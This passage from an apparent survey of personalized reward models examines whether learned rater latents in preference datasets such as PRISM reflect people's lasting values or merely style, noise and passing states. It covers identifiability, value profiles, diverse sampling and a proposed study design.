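A rater's preference about length is relatively easy to learn, because almost every pair of responses differs in length. A religious commitment affects only choices where religion is relevant. If religion is relevant in one conversation in ten, a rater needs ten times as many conversations to supply the same number of informative ones. But the commitment may have a much stronger effect when it does apply. For example, a few questions about grief would be enough to identify a rater who almost always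 picks the religious reply to them.

### Differences between occasions

The table for PRISM also shows how much a person's weights change from one conversation to the next. For length, the variation within a person is as large as the variation between people. For relevance to the prompt, nearly all the variation is within a person. Some of the variation within a person comes from the request, since people give length more weight when they discuss controversial topics.

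Psychologists distinguish traits, which last, from states, which depend on the situation. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the balance between them in written text. The study used three posts from different forums by each of 1,667 Reddit users. GPT-4o answered questionnaires about personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk as if it were the author of each post. Differences between people accounted for 26–28% of the variation in the scores, and differences between posts by the same person accounted for the other 72–74%.

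The second figure includes measurement error, which this calculation can't separate from a change of state. The error could be large, because the researchers extracted information from each post in two ways before passing it to GPT-4o, and the two scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. The scores are also a language model's guesses about people, and they don't directly measure which responses those people would choose.

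Even if the split is right, a model could still learn about people from posts with a trait share of 27%, because the average of seven such posts would have a reliability of 0.72 by the Spearman-Brown formula. For the weight on length, the corresponding share in one PRISM conversation is between 1.5% and 9%, depending on which of the two calculations above is more accurate. States make individual differences harder to learn, but in PRISM the larger obstacle is the random error in a few ratings.

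### Repeated moral choices

Researchers can measure consistency more directly by giving people the same choice again. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two hypothetical patients who needed a kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the number of child dependants, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the patients' sides of the screen shuffled.

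On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when some facts favored one option and other facts favored the other. So people were fairly consistent on a question much closer to personal values than answer length is. But if someone departs from their usual answer to a pair 20% of the time, a model of their lasting preferences can predict at most 80% of their answers to that pair.

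Keswani and colleagues also trained a small neural network on each person's own choices, and it made fewer errors than a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much training on individual choices helped. Still, individual preferences should be far easier to estimate here than in PRISM, because each person made at least 180 choices and, for most pairs, the researchers drew each of the eight facts independently at random.

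Some participants' preferences seemed to shift. Models fitted to two sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (the correlation between agreement and distance was −0.12). The personal models' error rate was 16 points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent, and in three of four tests their errors became more frequent further from the training session. Other participants came to rely on fewer facts. They may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them, and the researchers conclude that they can't tell which from choices alone.

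The timing of data collection therefore matters. In *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, Kadlec, Walsh and colleagues (2024) gave more than 250 people memory, perception and attention tasks over several days. Reliability rose with the number of trials, but they conclude that a trait-like measure may need data from more than one session. A latent variable fitted to one session could predict the rest of that session well because of a passing mood, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, but fail a week later.

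### Preferences constructed on the spot

A person may also have no settled preference to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on research showing that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. The same person may choose A over B directly but rate B higher on a scale. The researchers distinguish these constructed preferences from non-attitudes, which are answers people give despite having no opinion.

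Some people in PRISM rated nearly the same prompt and response more than once. Among 683 such pairs of ratings, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136, or 20%. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, response and language model were identical. One participant scored the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a standard offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.

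Ghafouri and colleagues classed 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. Because the cases were chosen for their large discrepancies, these shares are not estimates for PRISM as a whole. The classification also depends partly on content, so an inconsistent rating of a greeting counts as a non-attitude almost by definition.

Some ratings may be less contradictory than they look. PRISM participants rated up to four responses to an opening prompt side by side, and the same greeting could score high next to three failed answers and low next to three better ones. A reward model trained on pairs uses only the order within each set, and that order may be more stable than the scores.

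Wording had a clearer effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale 17% of the time. One person rated two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

A constructed preference can still be worth learning. Someone who favours the neutral reply in three out of four contexts has a weak preference for it, equivalent to a reward difference of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be reasonable. But the choice may depend on wording or order, in which case a latent would record how the researchers happened to present the options to that person.

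### Stated preferences after two years

The best evidence that people's views of AI last comes from PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues showed 530 returning participants the description of ideal AI behaviour that each had written almost two years earlier, and 92% agreed or strongly agreed that it still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. When given the option to edit the text, 47% did so, but most changes were small.

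Agreeing with one's own earlier words is easier than making the same choice again without a reminder. Many of the descriptions may also be so general that a person could endorse them while changing their mind about particular responses. Kirk and colleagues didn't ask participants to rate the 2023 responses a second time. Even within a single trial in 2025, participants gave their highest rating to the response they ranked first only 69% of the time.

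PRISM-X's comparison of P-DPO with the pooled model was the closest it came to testing whether people's choices last, because P-DPO's personal tokens came from the 2023 ratings. If those ratings reflected lasting preferences and the tokens captured them, the tokens should still have helped in 2025. P-DPO's advantage was small and uncertain. People's preferences may have changed, or a few conversations in 2023 may not have been enough to learn them.

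## Do the learned differences match people's values?

Suppose a rater latent is stable and improves predictions even after a researcher controls for length, formatting and refusals. The researcher still has to find out what the latent represents before calling what it adds a value. Looking at which raters have high or low numbers on the latent is not enough, because those numbers have no fixed meaning.

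### Why the coordinates have no fixed meaning

In models with shared basis rewards, a rater's reward is e(x, y)ᵀ V w, where V turns the embedding into basis rewards and w holds the rater's weights on them. Eldagla and colleagues point out that the predictions depend only on the product Vw. For any invertible matrix R, replacing V with VR and w with R⁻¹w gives

(VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw,

so every reward and every predicted choice stays the same.

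Suppose the two basis rewards are detail and warmth. Ana likes both, so her weights are (1, 1). Ben likes detail but dislikes warmth, so his weights are (1, −1). Let R have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The new basis rewards are then detail plus warmth and detail minus warmth, and everyone's weights change to match. The table compares the two versions for a response A that beats response B by 1 on detail and by 0.5 on warmth.

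| Invented example | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Basis rewards | detail; warmth | detail + warmth; detail − warmth |
| A's lead over B on each | 1; 0.5 | 1.5; 0.5 |
| Ana's weights | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Ben's weights | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Ana's reward difference | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ben's reward difference | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ana and Ben seem to agree about one thing and disagree about another in the original version, but they seem to have nothing in common in the new one. Both versions make identical predictions for every pair, so more preference data can't show which is right. The penalties in Reward Basis Decomposition don't help either, because they also depend only on the products of V and the weights.

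Distances between raters are just as arbitrary. If we divide the detail reward by ten and multiply every rater's weight on it by ten, the predictions stay the same, but raters who differ in how much they like detail end up ten times further apart along that axis. This rescaling can make clusters appear or disappear in a plot of the latents.

LoRe requires weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which excludes most choices of R, but not all. If every rater's weight on the first of two basis rewards lies between 0.2 and 0.8, a researcher could replace the two with an 80:20 blend and a 20:80 blend. The weights would then lie between 0 and 1, and each rater's reward would be the same. In VPL, the first layer of the reward network can undo a rotation of z, so the axes of z have no fixed meaning either.

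Each rater's product Vw doesn't depend on R. It is a direction in embedding space, and responses further along it get a higher reward from that rater. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only these directions. Where they need separate axes, they propose using the directions along which raters' rewards differ most. These don't depend on R either, but they may not correspond to criteria that any rater uses.

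Quite different directions in embedding space can rank the responses that people actually see in nearly the same way. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted a shared direction to each half of their 941 Community Alignment raters, the two directions had a cosine of only 0.37 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Yet the scores from the two directions correlated at 0.92 on held-out pairs. It is therefore safer to describe a latent by the responses it favours than by its vector.

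### Naming a direction

One way to interpret a learned direction is to compare it with the directions of named concepts. Eldagla and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses that differed in one concept, such as confidence. They took the average difference between the paired embeddings as the concept's direction. If a concept's direction has a high cosine with a learned direction, the reward model probably favours that concept.

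Of eleven concepts, confidence best matched the shared direction in Community Alignment, with a cosine of only 0.08. Seven concepts matched better than random directions usually do, but the one labelled "values" did not (cosine 0.03). The "values" direction was also almost identical to the "safety" direction (cosine 0.98), so even a strong match with "values" would not have distinguished it from "safety". The two directions may be so similar because both sets of texts contrasted good responses with bad ones.

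Eldagla and colleagues then gave two language models exactly the same prompts for six of the concepts and compared the resulting directions.

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |
| Mean | 0.67 |

A shortage of examples can't explain the disagreement, because directions from two halves of the same model's texts had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99. For repetition, the cosine between the two models' directions was slightly negative, so a reward that rises along one would tend to fall slightly along the other, although both models had followed the prompt correctly. A concept direction averages every difference between the two sets of texts, including unrequested ones. For example, one model might make its repetitive texts longer while the other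 makes them shorter.

The matches with the shared direction are far weaker than the agreement between the two language models, so small changes in the concept directions can alter the conclusions. When Eldagla and colleagues repeated the comparison with the second model's texts, the concepts ranked in the same order, but diversity no longer stood out from random directions. They recommend reporting which model wrote the texts or averaging over several models.

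On real data, they named only the shared direction this way. They interpreted personal directions only for simulated raters, whose preferences they had set themselves. The real raters' fitted personal directions were so similar to the shared one that there was little difference to name.

### Stated priorities in PRISM

A more direct approach is to ask people what matters to them and check whether their choices match their answers. Chen and colleagues did this with PRISM, whose participants rated how important seven attributes of AI responses were to them. For each attribute, the researchers chose a feature that a program can compute from the text. For example, the frequency of cautious phrases stood in for safety, and similarity to the participant's self-description stood in for reflecting their values.

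They let the weight that participant i gives to feature k depend on the survey:

weight = β_k + γ_k S_ik

Here S_ik is the participant's relative priority, meaning how far they rated attribute k above their own average, in standard deviations. If people reward what they say they care about, γ_k should be positive. In the main planned test, γ_k averaged 0.09 rating points across the seven attributes, with a standard error of 0.08, which is consistent with no relationship.

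The features may have been poor measures of the attributes. Participants also rated how well their favourite response had done on each attribute, and their ratings of its safety were almost unrelated to its use of cautious phrases. Their ratings of its factuality were more closely related to its length than to the numbers and names meant to indicate factual content.

Chen and colleagues therefore tried a measure based on perceptions. They used half of the participants to estimate how strong people perceived each of PRISM's 21 language models to be on each attribute. They then tested whether participants in the other half favoured models perceived as strong on the attributes those participants prioritised.

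| Measure of the attribute, all in one joint model | Average γ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Feature chosen to match the attribute | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| All twelve features, weighted to predict perceptions | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the language model | 0.85 | 0.23 |

People who put safety above other attributes gave somewhat higher ratings to models that others perceived as safe, even though they didn't reward cautious phrases. A general liking for good models doesn't explain this. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, the average was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairing in a model without the other two measures. Part of the advantage of a model's reputation over text features may come from averaging many people's judgments, which reduces noise.

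The effect is small compared with the average weight on length, which is 5.56 points. Adding the priorities and perceptions to the pooled model barely changed held-out accuracy (0.02 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.17).

By contrast, participants' written comments about length closely matched their ratings. Chen and colleagues searched the feedback on each participant's other conversations for requests for shorter or longer answers. Going from no requests to a request for shorter answers in every conversation would lower the weight on length by 6.16 points (standard error 1.54), enough to cancel the average liking for length. That is an extrapolation, because the search found such requests from only 7% of participants and missed most indirect ones. Requests from earlier conversations alone also predicted a weight 3.50 points lower.

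A latent that perfectly recorded each participant's taste for length would therefore agree with these requests but be only weakly related to the participants' relative priorities in the survey. A latent that matches a survey poorly could still be meaningful, because the survey may have measured something else.

### Values written in words

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes each rater in words instead of uninterpretable coordinates. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads some of a rater's past ratings and writes a list of values or beliefs that the rater may hold. A smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, learns to predict the rater's other ratings from this profile.

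To compare profiles with other information about a rater, they trained the smaller model separately on each kind and once with no rater information. The usable information is the resulting drop in the average loss on new raters:

information = loss without rater information − loss with it

Gains are measured in nats. A gain of 0.1 nats means the model gives the rater's actual answer about 10% more probability on average, for example 55% instead of 50%.

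| Information in nats (accuracy in brackets) | No rater information | Past ratings | Written profile | All demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, US opinion surveys | 0 (52.0%) | 0.158 (62.3%) | 0.117 (60.3%) | 0.128 (61.0%) |
| Hate speech | 0 (70.5%) | 0.079 (76.3%) | 0.060 (74.8%) | 0.003 (70.7%) |
| DICES, toxic chatbot conversations | 0 (71.8%) | 0.105 (77.0%) | 0.074 (75.7%) | 0.002 (71.6%) |
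| PRISM, choices between AI responses | 0 (56.6%) | 0.009 (58.0%) | 0.020 (60.4%) | 0.005 (58.6%) |

In the three larger datasets, the profiles kept at least 70% of the information in the ratings they summarised. The PRISM results are too noisy to rank the sources, because each accuracy has a margin of error of around two points. Sorensen and colleagues report an even larger gain on a fourth large dataset, ValuePrism, but its "raters" are values, rights and duties, such as a belief in individual liberty, rather than people.

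Personal information helps much more here than it did in most tests of reward models on PRISM and Community Alignment. The models with and without rater information had the same training, so comparing them is fair. One reason for the larger benefit is that each DICES rater supplied about 400 ratings. Another is that the raters labeled single conversations, which makes it easy to predict the labels of someone who calls more conversations toxic than other people do. When the task is to compare two responses, a tendency that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out.

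That tendency seems to account for much of the gain in DICES. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted its raters into two groups, each with a single profile, they kept 60% of the information. One profile describes a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other describes a strong reaction to negativity and hate speech. This difference could come from a commitment to free speech or from how strictly someone reads the word "toxic".

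Some entries in the profiles clearly aren't values. One DICES profile lists inconsistency in applying criteria, and another lists a focus on the last turn of the conversation. These are labelling habits. The PRISM profiles include preferences for simplicity and for comprehensive answers, which are tastes. The encoder was instructed to list values and beliefs, so it was bound to describe whatever it found as one or the other.

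To check that the wording matters, Sorensen and colleagues gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted answers. Gemini matched them correctly 80% of the time for PRISM and 90–96% for the other datasets. The smaller model therefore uses the profiles in a way that makes sense to a reader. This doesn't show that a profile is true of the rater, because different values can lead to the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work to ask people whether their profiles represent them.

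### Demographics and annotator embeddings

Some models that predict subjective labels, such as whether a comment is hateful, learn a vector for each annotator. This vector, called an annotator embedding, is equivalent to a rater-specific latent variable. Other models use the annotator's demographics instead, in the hope that people with similar backgrounds judge similarly.

However, a full set of demographics can identify a rater much as a name would. The hate-speech dataset records 18 facts about each of 864 raters. Even if each fact had only two possible answers, there would be 262,144 combinations, so many raters probably have a unique one. If the same people appear in training and testing, a model can learn one person's labelling habits and associate them with that person's combination. The improvement from recognising individuals would then look like an effect of demographics.

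Sorensen and colleagues avoided this by testing on raters who were not in the training data. For these raters, demographics added almost nothing on hate speech or toxicity. Sorensen and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Orlikowski and others as evidence that demographic groups can be unrelated to people's judgments in subjective language tasks.

The exception is OpinionQA, where demographics carried slightly more information than the written profiles. Most of that information came from political ideology (0.091 nats on its own) and party (0.069). Religion gave 0.022, and race, sex and income each gave 0.004 or less. For hate-speech raters, the most informative single fact was how important religion was to them, at 0.010 nats. The demographic variables that predict best are thus the ones closest to questions about values.

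OpinionQA also provides a modest independent check on the written profiles. Sorensen and colleagues' method received no demographic data, but one of the groups it found consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals. However, the raters had been answering political questions, so their answers already reflected their politics.

### When a stated value and a stated style conflict

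A reward model with rater latents has to infer both values and tastes from raters' choices. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested an easier case, in which the reward model is given a description of what the user wants. It defines values as moral and cultural beliefs, and style as features of communication such as tone and length.

Each simulated user pairs one of 18 sets of answers from real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, with one of 16 combinations of style preferences. GPT-4o wrote two responses to each of 24 prompts from PRISM, one closer to a given value and one further from it, and then rewrote them in different styles. Six models, all since superseded, had to choose the response that suited the user. Four were general language models acting as judges, and two were dedicated reward models.

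The best model was correct about 75% of the time when given the full description, which contained about 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%. Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 could judge perfectly from the relevant statements, so the 99% figure mostly confirms that the task is solvable. The task is hard with the full description because the model must find the relevant statement among all the others.

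In one comparison, models chose between a response that matched the user's values in a style the user disliked and one that matched the style but fitted the values less well. The instructions didn't say which should take priority. On average, the models favored the style match by 33 percentage points, or roughly 66% to 34%. The largest gap was 47 points. The preference for style remained when Ghate and colleagues supplied only four statements of each kind, which suggests that it didn't result merely from burying one relevant value among 200 statements.

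The test may still have made style easier to see than values. Verbose responses averaged 218 words and concise ones 49, whereas the response that fitted a value less well was sometimes only more neutral. Choosing the response that matched the style also wasn't a mistake, because the description didn't rank style below the value and no real person judged which response was better.

The result nevertheless suggests a problem for rater latents. The model with the 47-point gap was a Skywork reward model, from the same family as the one that supplied Eldagla and colleagues' embeddings. If such embeddings represent style more clearly than moral stance, a latent that relies on them will learn a rater's stylistic preferences more easily than their values. Ghate and colleagues didn't train any latents, so their experiment can't confirm this.

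### Comparing latents with a values questionnaire

None of these four studies compares a reward model's rater latents with an independent values questionnaire. Eldagla and colleagues learn latents but don't relate them to survey answers. Chen and colleagues relate survey answers to ratings, but they use feature weights rather than latents. Sorensen and colleagues infer values from the same kind of ratings they predict. Ghate and colleagues start from a real questionnaire but simulate the users' preferences.

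In such a comparison, correlating each coordinate with each survey question would give results that depend on R, because the coordinates are arbitrary. Predicting each survey answer from all the coordinates together avoids this, since ordinary linear regression gives the same predictions whatever R is. The researcher would need to test those predictions on new raters, because a regression with many coordinates can fit chance patterns.

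Noise would hide much of any real relationship. The correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

true correlation × √(reliability of the latent × reliability of the survey).

Suppose the survey has a reliability of 0.7 and the latent has a reliability of about 0.08, the more pessimistic estimate for a PRISM participant's weight on length from six conversations. A perfect correlation would then appear as 0.24, and a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.07. A correlation of 0.07 is 2.6 standard errors from zero with 1,400 people but only one standard error from zero with 200, so a researcher with 200 raters would probably miss it.

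A clear match could also be misleading. If religious participants ask more questions about religion, a latent that encodes only topics will predict religiosity in the survey. Researchers should check whether the latent predicts the survey answers better than the participants' prompts alone.

### Can a taste express a value?

All of this assumes that researchers can tell a value from a taste. Preferences about response length and refusals are the hardest to classify, because people differ stably in how much weight they give to each, and either preference could follow from a deeper commitment.

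Such weights could count as values because a value has to affect choices somehow, and it may do so through a simple property of the text. For example, a teacher might prefer short answers on every subject because they believe AI models should leave people to think for themselves. The teacher's negative weight on length would be stable, appear across topics, and come from a belief about what matters.

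Chen and colleagues found two patterns that fit this view. Participants who said it was more important for an AI model to reflect their values gave less weight to length, with the weight falling by 0.78 rating points for each standard deviation of importance. The researchers hadn't expected this and don't explain it, so it needs replication. Participants overall also penalised refusal language 1.18 points less in conversations about controversial topics. They may have been judging whether the model had a good reason to decline, since a dislike of the stock phrases alone should have varied little with the topic.

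However, the weight doesn't include the rater's reason for the preference. Another rater could have the same weight on length as the teacher because they read on a small screen or are in a hurry, and that weight could change when they buy a larger phone. Under Ghate and colleagues' definitions, length is a matter of style whatever the rater's motive, because a long response and a short one can take the same moral position.

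The teacher's weight on length results from a value, but a latent that records only the weight has not captured that value. Suppose the teacher must choose between a long reply that uses questions to guide a student through a problem and a short reply that gives the answer. A latent for length predicts that the teacher will choose the short reply, whereas a latent that had captured the value would predict the long one.

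## What preference data would separate values from style?

If every reply that guided the student were short, the teacher's value and a preference for short replies would always predict the same choice, and no number of labels would let a model distinguish them.

To separate a value from a style, researchers need pairs of responses that differ on the value but match in length and format. Many raters should judge the same prompts, so that differences in what people ask don't get mistaken for differences in what they prefer, and the prompts should cover several topics. Raters should also make some choices twice, ideally weeks apart, to show which preferences last.

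The two main datasets provide only some of the data needed to separate values from style. PRISM has one rater per prompt. Community Alignment has an average of at least seven shared prompts per rater, but a given pair of raters may have none in common.

### Why ordinary samples hide disagreement

Zhang and colleagues measured how often responses differ in the values they express, using the two main dimensions of variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

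Their survey participants chose among replies to everyday requests, such as travel recommendations and help with writing. In all five countries, people's choices spread widely along both dimensions, with the average near the middle. The researchers then sent the same prompts to 21 language models, 20 times each, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. In English, every model's answers were almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range.

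Sampling several answers from the same model rarely produced a variety of values. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival answer. If the samples were independent and all prompts were alike, 15% would mean that about 4% of individual answers were traditional, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, did not reliably increase the variety of values.

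A rater with traditional values who judged 20 such sets would therefore see a traditional option in about three. In the other 17, the rater would have to choose on some other basis, such as length or tone, and a latent variable fitted to those choices would reflect that basis instead of the rater's values.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes similar ones less likely. In their experiments, a single model wrote all four responses at once when told to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although neither value appeared in the instruction.

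They also tested whether this makes values easier to learn. They compared three sets of responses to PRISM's opening prompts: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o labelled pairs of responses in favour of one value at a time, and they fine-tuned models on the labels. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets expressed the chosen value hardly more than the original models did, with win rates close to 50%. With negatively correlated samples, win rates were around 70–90%.

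One model told to vary its answers thus produced more useful comparisons than 21 models sampled independently. The same GPT-4o judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so the win rates may be too high, but this applies to all three sets. The labels also followed a single value consistently, which real raters don't do.

For Community Alignment, the researchers generated three of the four responses at the start of each conversation with an instruction to vary values, and added one ordinary Llama response. That instruction does not keep length and format equal, so a reply expressing traditional values may also be longer or warmer. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal terms in this dataset, despite its greater variety.

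### How much raters need to differ

Varied responses reveal little about a preference that no rater has. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives a condition on how much raters must differ. As in LoRe and similar models, rater i's reward for response y to prompt x is λ_i · φ(x, y), where φ is a vector of J shared features and λ_i holds the rater's weights on them. The aim is to identify each rater's highest-reward response to each prompt. Regret is how much lower the rater's reward is for the response the model picks.

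The proof makes several assumptions:

- Prompts are independent of who is rating.
- The raters are a fixed, finite group.
- Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to more than two responses.
- The true rewards are among those the model can represent.
- Each rater has one best response to every prompt, ahead of all others by at least a fixed margin.

The diversity condition requires the raters' weights to be varied enough that the rewards reflect every difference in φ that would change some rater's best response. This holds if the average of λ_i λ_iᵀ across raters has full rank, which means that their weights span all J dimensions. In the earlier example, Ana's weights on detail and warmth were (1, 1) and Ben's were (1, −1), so the average is the identity matrix, which has full rank. Three raters with weights (1, 1), (2, 2) and (0.5, 0.5) would fail this rank test, because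 their choices depend only on the sum of detail and warmth.

When the diversity condition holds, Kang proves that a simple learner, which refits after every choice and favours responses it currently scores highly, keeps its total regret below a fixed limit. When the condition fails, total regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of choices for every learner in the class the proof considers. Diversity is therefore necessary and sufficient for bounded total regret, but it isn't necessary for learning in general, because a learner whose total regret grows only logarithmically still makes mistakes less and less often.

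The diversity condition may add little to the other assumptions. If two reward functions differ by less than half the margin on every response, they agree on every rater's best response. Diversity fails only if the model allows reward functions with arbitrarily close scores but different best responses, which the fixed margin seems to rule out. Kang's theorem for data collected in advance gives a similarly strong guarantee without assuming diversity.

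Diversity matters more clearly for new raters, whom the theorem doesn't cover. A model that has learned only the sum of detail and warmth can represent the three raters in the example perfectly, but it can't represent Ben.

Kang tested the theory only on simulated raters. In the main test, ten of them made 40,000 choices each, while the median rater in Community Alignment made 67. The last mistake came after about 103,000 of the 400,000 total choices in one run, 225,000 in another and 380,000 in a third. All the simulated groups satisfied the diversity condition, so the tests don't show what happens without it.

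The theorem also leaves out much of what makes values hard to identify. It doesn't apply when raters write their own prompts, as they did in PRISM. "Best response" means the best one that the original language model could produce, so if that model never writes religious replies, a religious rater's best response is a secular one. The dimensions of φ can represent anything, so raters who differed only in their tastes for length, lists and emoji could satisfy the condition.

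### Responses written to fit a person's criteria

Researchers can also construct the pairs they need. *Personalized RewardBench* used Gemini 3 Flash to write two responses to each of 2,830 questions, each from a different user. One response satisfied the user's criteria and the other deliberately avoided them. The first counts as preferred because it was written to meet the criteria, and no user chose between the two.

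Five annotators scored the responses from 1 to 5. On the user's criteria, the preferred responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 in each subject area and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. The two were meant to be equally good in other respects, but the preferred responses averaged 4.9 to 5.0 on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.7. A pooled model could use that difference to predict which response was preferred without any information about the user.

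*Personalized RewardBench* then checks for stylistic shortcuts in three ways. The first is word overlap, measured with ROUGE-1, which gives identical texts a score of 1. The two responses in a pair scored about 0.40 on average. The paper presents this as close similarity, but that is hard to judge without the score for two ordinary answers to the same question. The preferred responses also shared more words with the user's criteria (0.30 to 0.34) than the rejected ones (0.18 to 0.21), so a model that receives the criteria might get some pairs right just by matching words.

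They also trained simple classifiers to recognise preferred responses from style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and was right 61% to 65% of the time. The other used five measures, including length and punctuation, and was right 62% to 65% of the time. Chance is 50%, so style carries real information, although they conclude that it doesn't reliably identify the preferred response. If the classifiers judged responses one at a time, as the description suggests, comparing two responses should be easier. Under standard assumptions (normally distributed scores, independent within a pair), 65% on single responses corresponds to about 71% on pairs. That is close to what the best reward models score without any information about the user.

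Finally, another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, paraphrased every response. Word overlap within pairs fell from 0.40 to 0.34, but the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. The models therefore weren't relying on exact wording. But a paraphrase usually keeps a response's level of detail and approximate length, so this test can't rule out shortcuts based on those.

*Personalized RewardBench* has only one question per user, so it can't show whether a preference persists across topics. Many of its criteria also concern neither values nor style, such as whether a response includes advice on communicating with a supervisor.

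### The case for targeted interventions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that researchers should control what real raters compare, instead of just recording the choices people make while using an AI model. They also show how much information researchers lose when properties of the responses are correlated.

Suppose a rater cares about two properties, and the differences between responses on these properties follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ. The share of pairs in which the two properties favour opposite responses is

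½ − arcsin(ρ) / π.

The share of pairs in which the two properties favor different responses is 50% when their correlation ρ is 0, 28% when it is 0.63, and 14% when it is 0.9. If the rater's choices contain no noise, only these pairs can show which property matters more, because in the others both properties favor the same response. For example, if religious content and length had a correlation of 0.9, only about ten of 67 comparisons by one rater would be between a more religious reply and a longer one. A researcher who controls the responses can make the two properties conflict in every pair.

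Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating pairs of responses that differ in only one property and balancing these pairs across groups of raters. They also recommend asking raters to explain their choices, mainly for responses whose properties the model predicts with the least certainty.

With such pairs, a researcher can calculate an average marginal component effect. For a property k, this is

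the average over z of P(response with k preferred to response without k, when both otherwise have properties z).

A result of 50% means the property makes no difference on average. The formula describes a population, but a researcher can calculate the same average for one rater who has judged enough pairs.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose these ideas as research directions and haven't tested them. As with counterfactual rewriting, the main practical difficulty is changing one property without changing others. They note that complete answers are rarely brief, and removing faith from a reply to a grieving person may also make it less warm.

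### An illustrative study

The following hypothetical study tries to separate one value (whether a rater wants replies to draw on religious faith) from one aspect of style (length).

- **Raters:** 300 people, about half of whom say that religion is important to them.
- **Prompts:** 40, written by the researchers, with ten each about grief, marriage, raising children and work. Everyone judges all 40 and imagines having asked the question.
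- **Replies:** four per prompt, covering each combination of religious or secular and short (60 words) or long (150 words). All are in plain paragraphs.
- **Comparisons:** three per prompt. A value pair differs only in religious content, a length pair differs only in length, and a mixed pair differs in both.
- **Repeats:** 30 of the 120 comparisons again after four weeks, with the replies on opposite sides of the screen.

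Each rater makes 150 choices, for a total of 45,000, about a fifth as many as in Community Alignment. Before the study, other readers rate the replies for warmth and clarity, and the researchers revise any value pair whose replies differ on either. Raters complete a questionnaire about their religious values only at the end, so that it can't influence their choices.

The researchers first count how often each rater picks the religious reply in the value pairs, which doesn't require a reward model. With 40 pairs, the standard error of each rater's rate is at most 8 percentage points. If raters' true rates average 50% and have a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability is about 0.88. With the ten pairs from one topic, it is about 0.66, so the correlation between two topics would be only about 0.66 even if each rater's preference were the same on both.

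They then fit a rater latent to the choices from three topics, holding out a few prompts from each, and test it on those prompts and on the fourth topic. The comparison model has one score shared by all raters and a separate length weight for each rater. The length weights can't help predict choices on the value pairs, because both replies in each pair are equally long.

| Result | What it would show |
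|---|---|
| The latent improves prediction of value pairs in the unseen topic, and raters make the same choices four weeks later | A lasting preference about religious content that doesn't depend on length or topic. If the latent also predicts the questionnaire answers, this would be good evidence of a value |
| It improves prediction of value pairs only in the topics used for training | A narrower preference, such as wanting religious replies about grief but not about work |
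| It improves prediction in the first session, but raters choose differently four weeks later | A passing mood, or a preference that raters formed on the spot |
| Without the separate length weights, it improves prediction of length pairs but not value pairs | A taste for long or short replies |
| It doesn't help with value pairs, although the counts show stable differences between raters | A failure of the method or the embeddings, since the differences are in the data |
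| It doesn't help, and the counts show no stable differences | Raters don't differ on this value, or these replies don't bring the difference out |

The embeddings could realistically fail. Eldagla and colleagues calculated that the directions for their eleven named concepts overlapped so much that they amounted to only about 3.5 independent directions.

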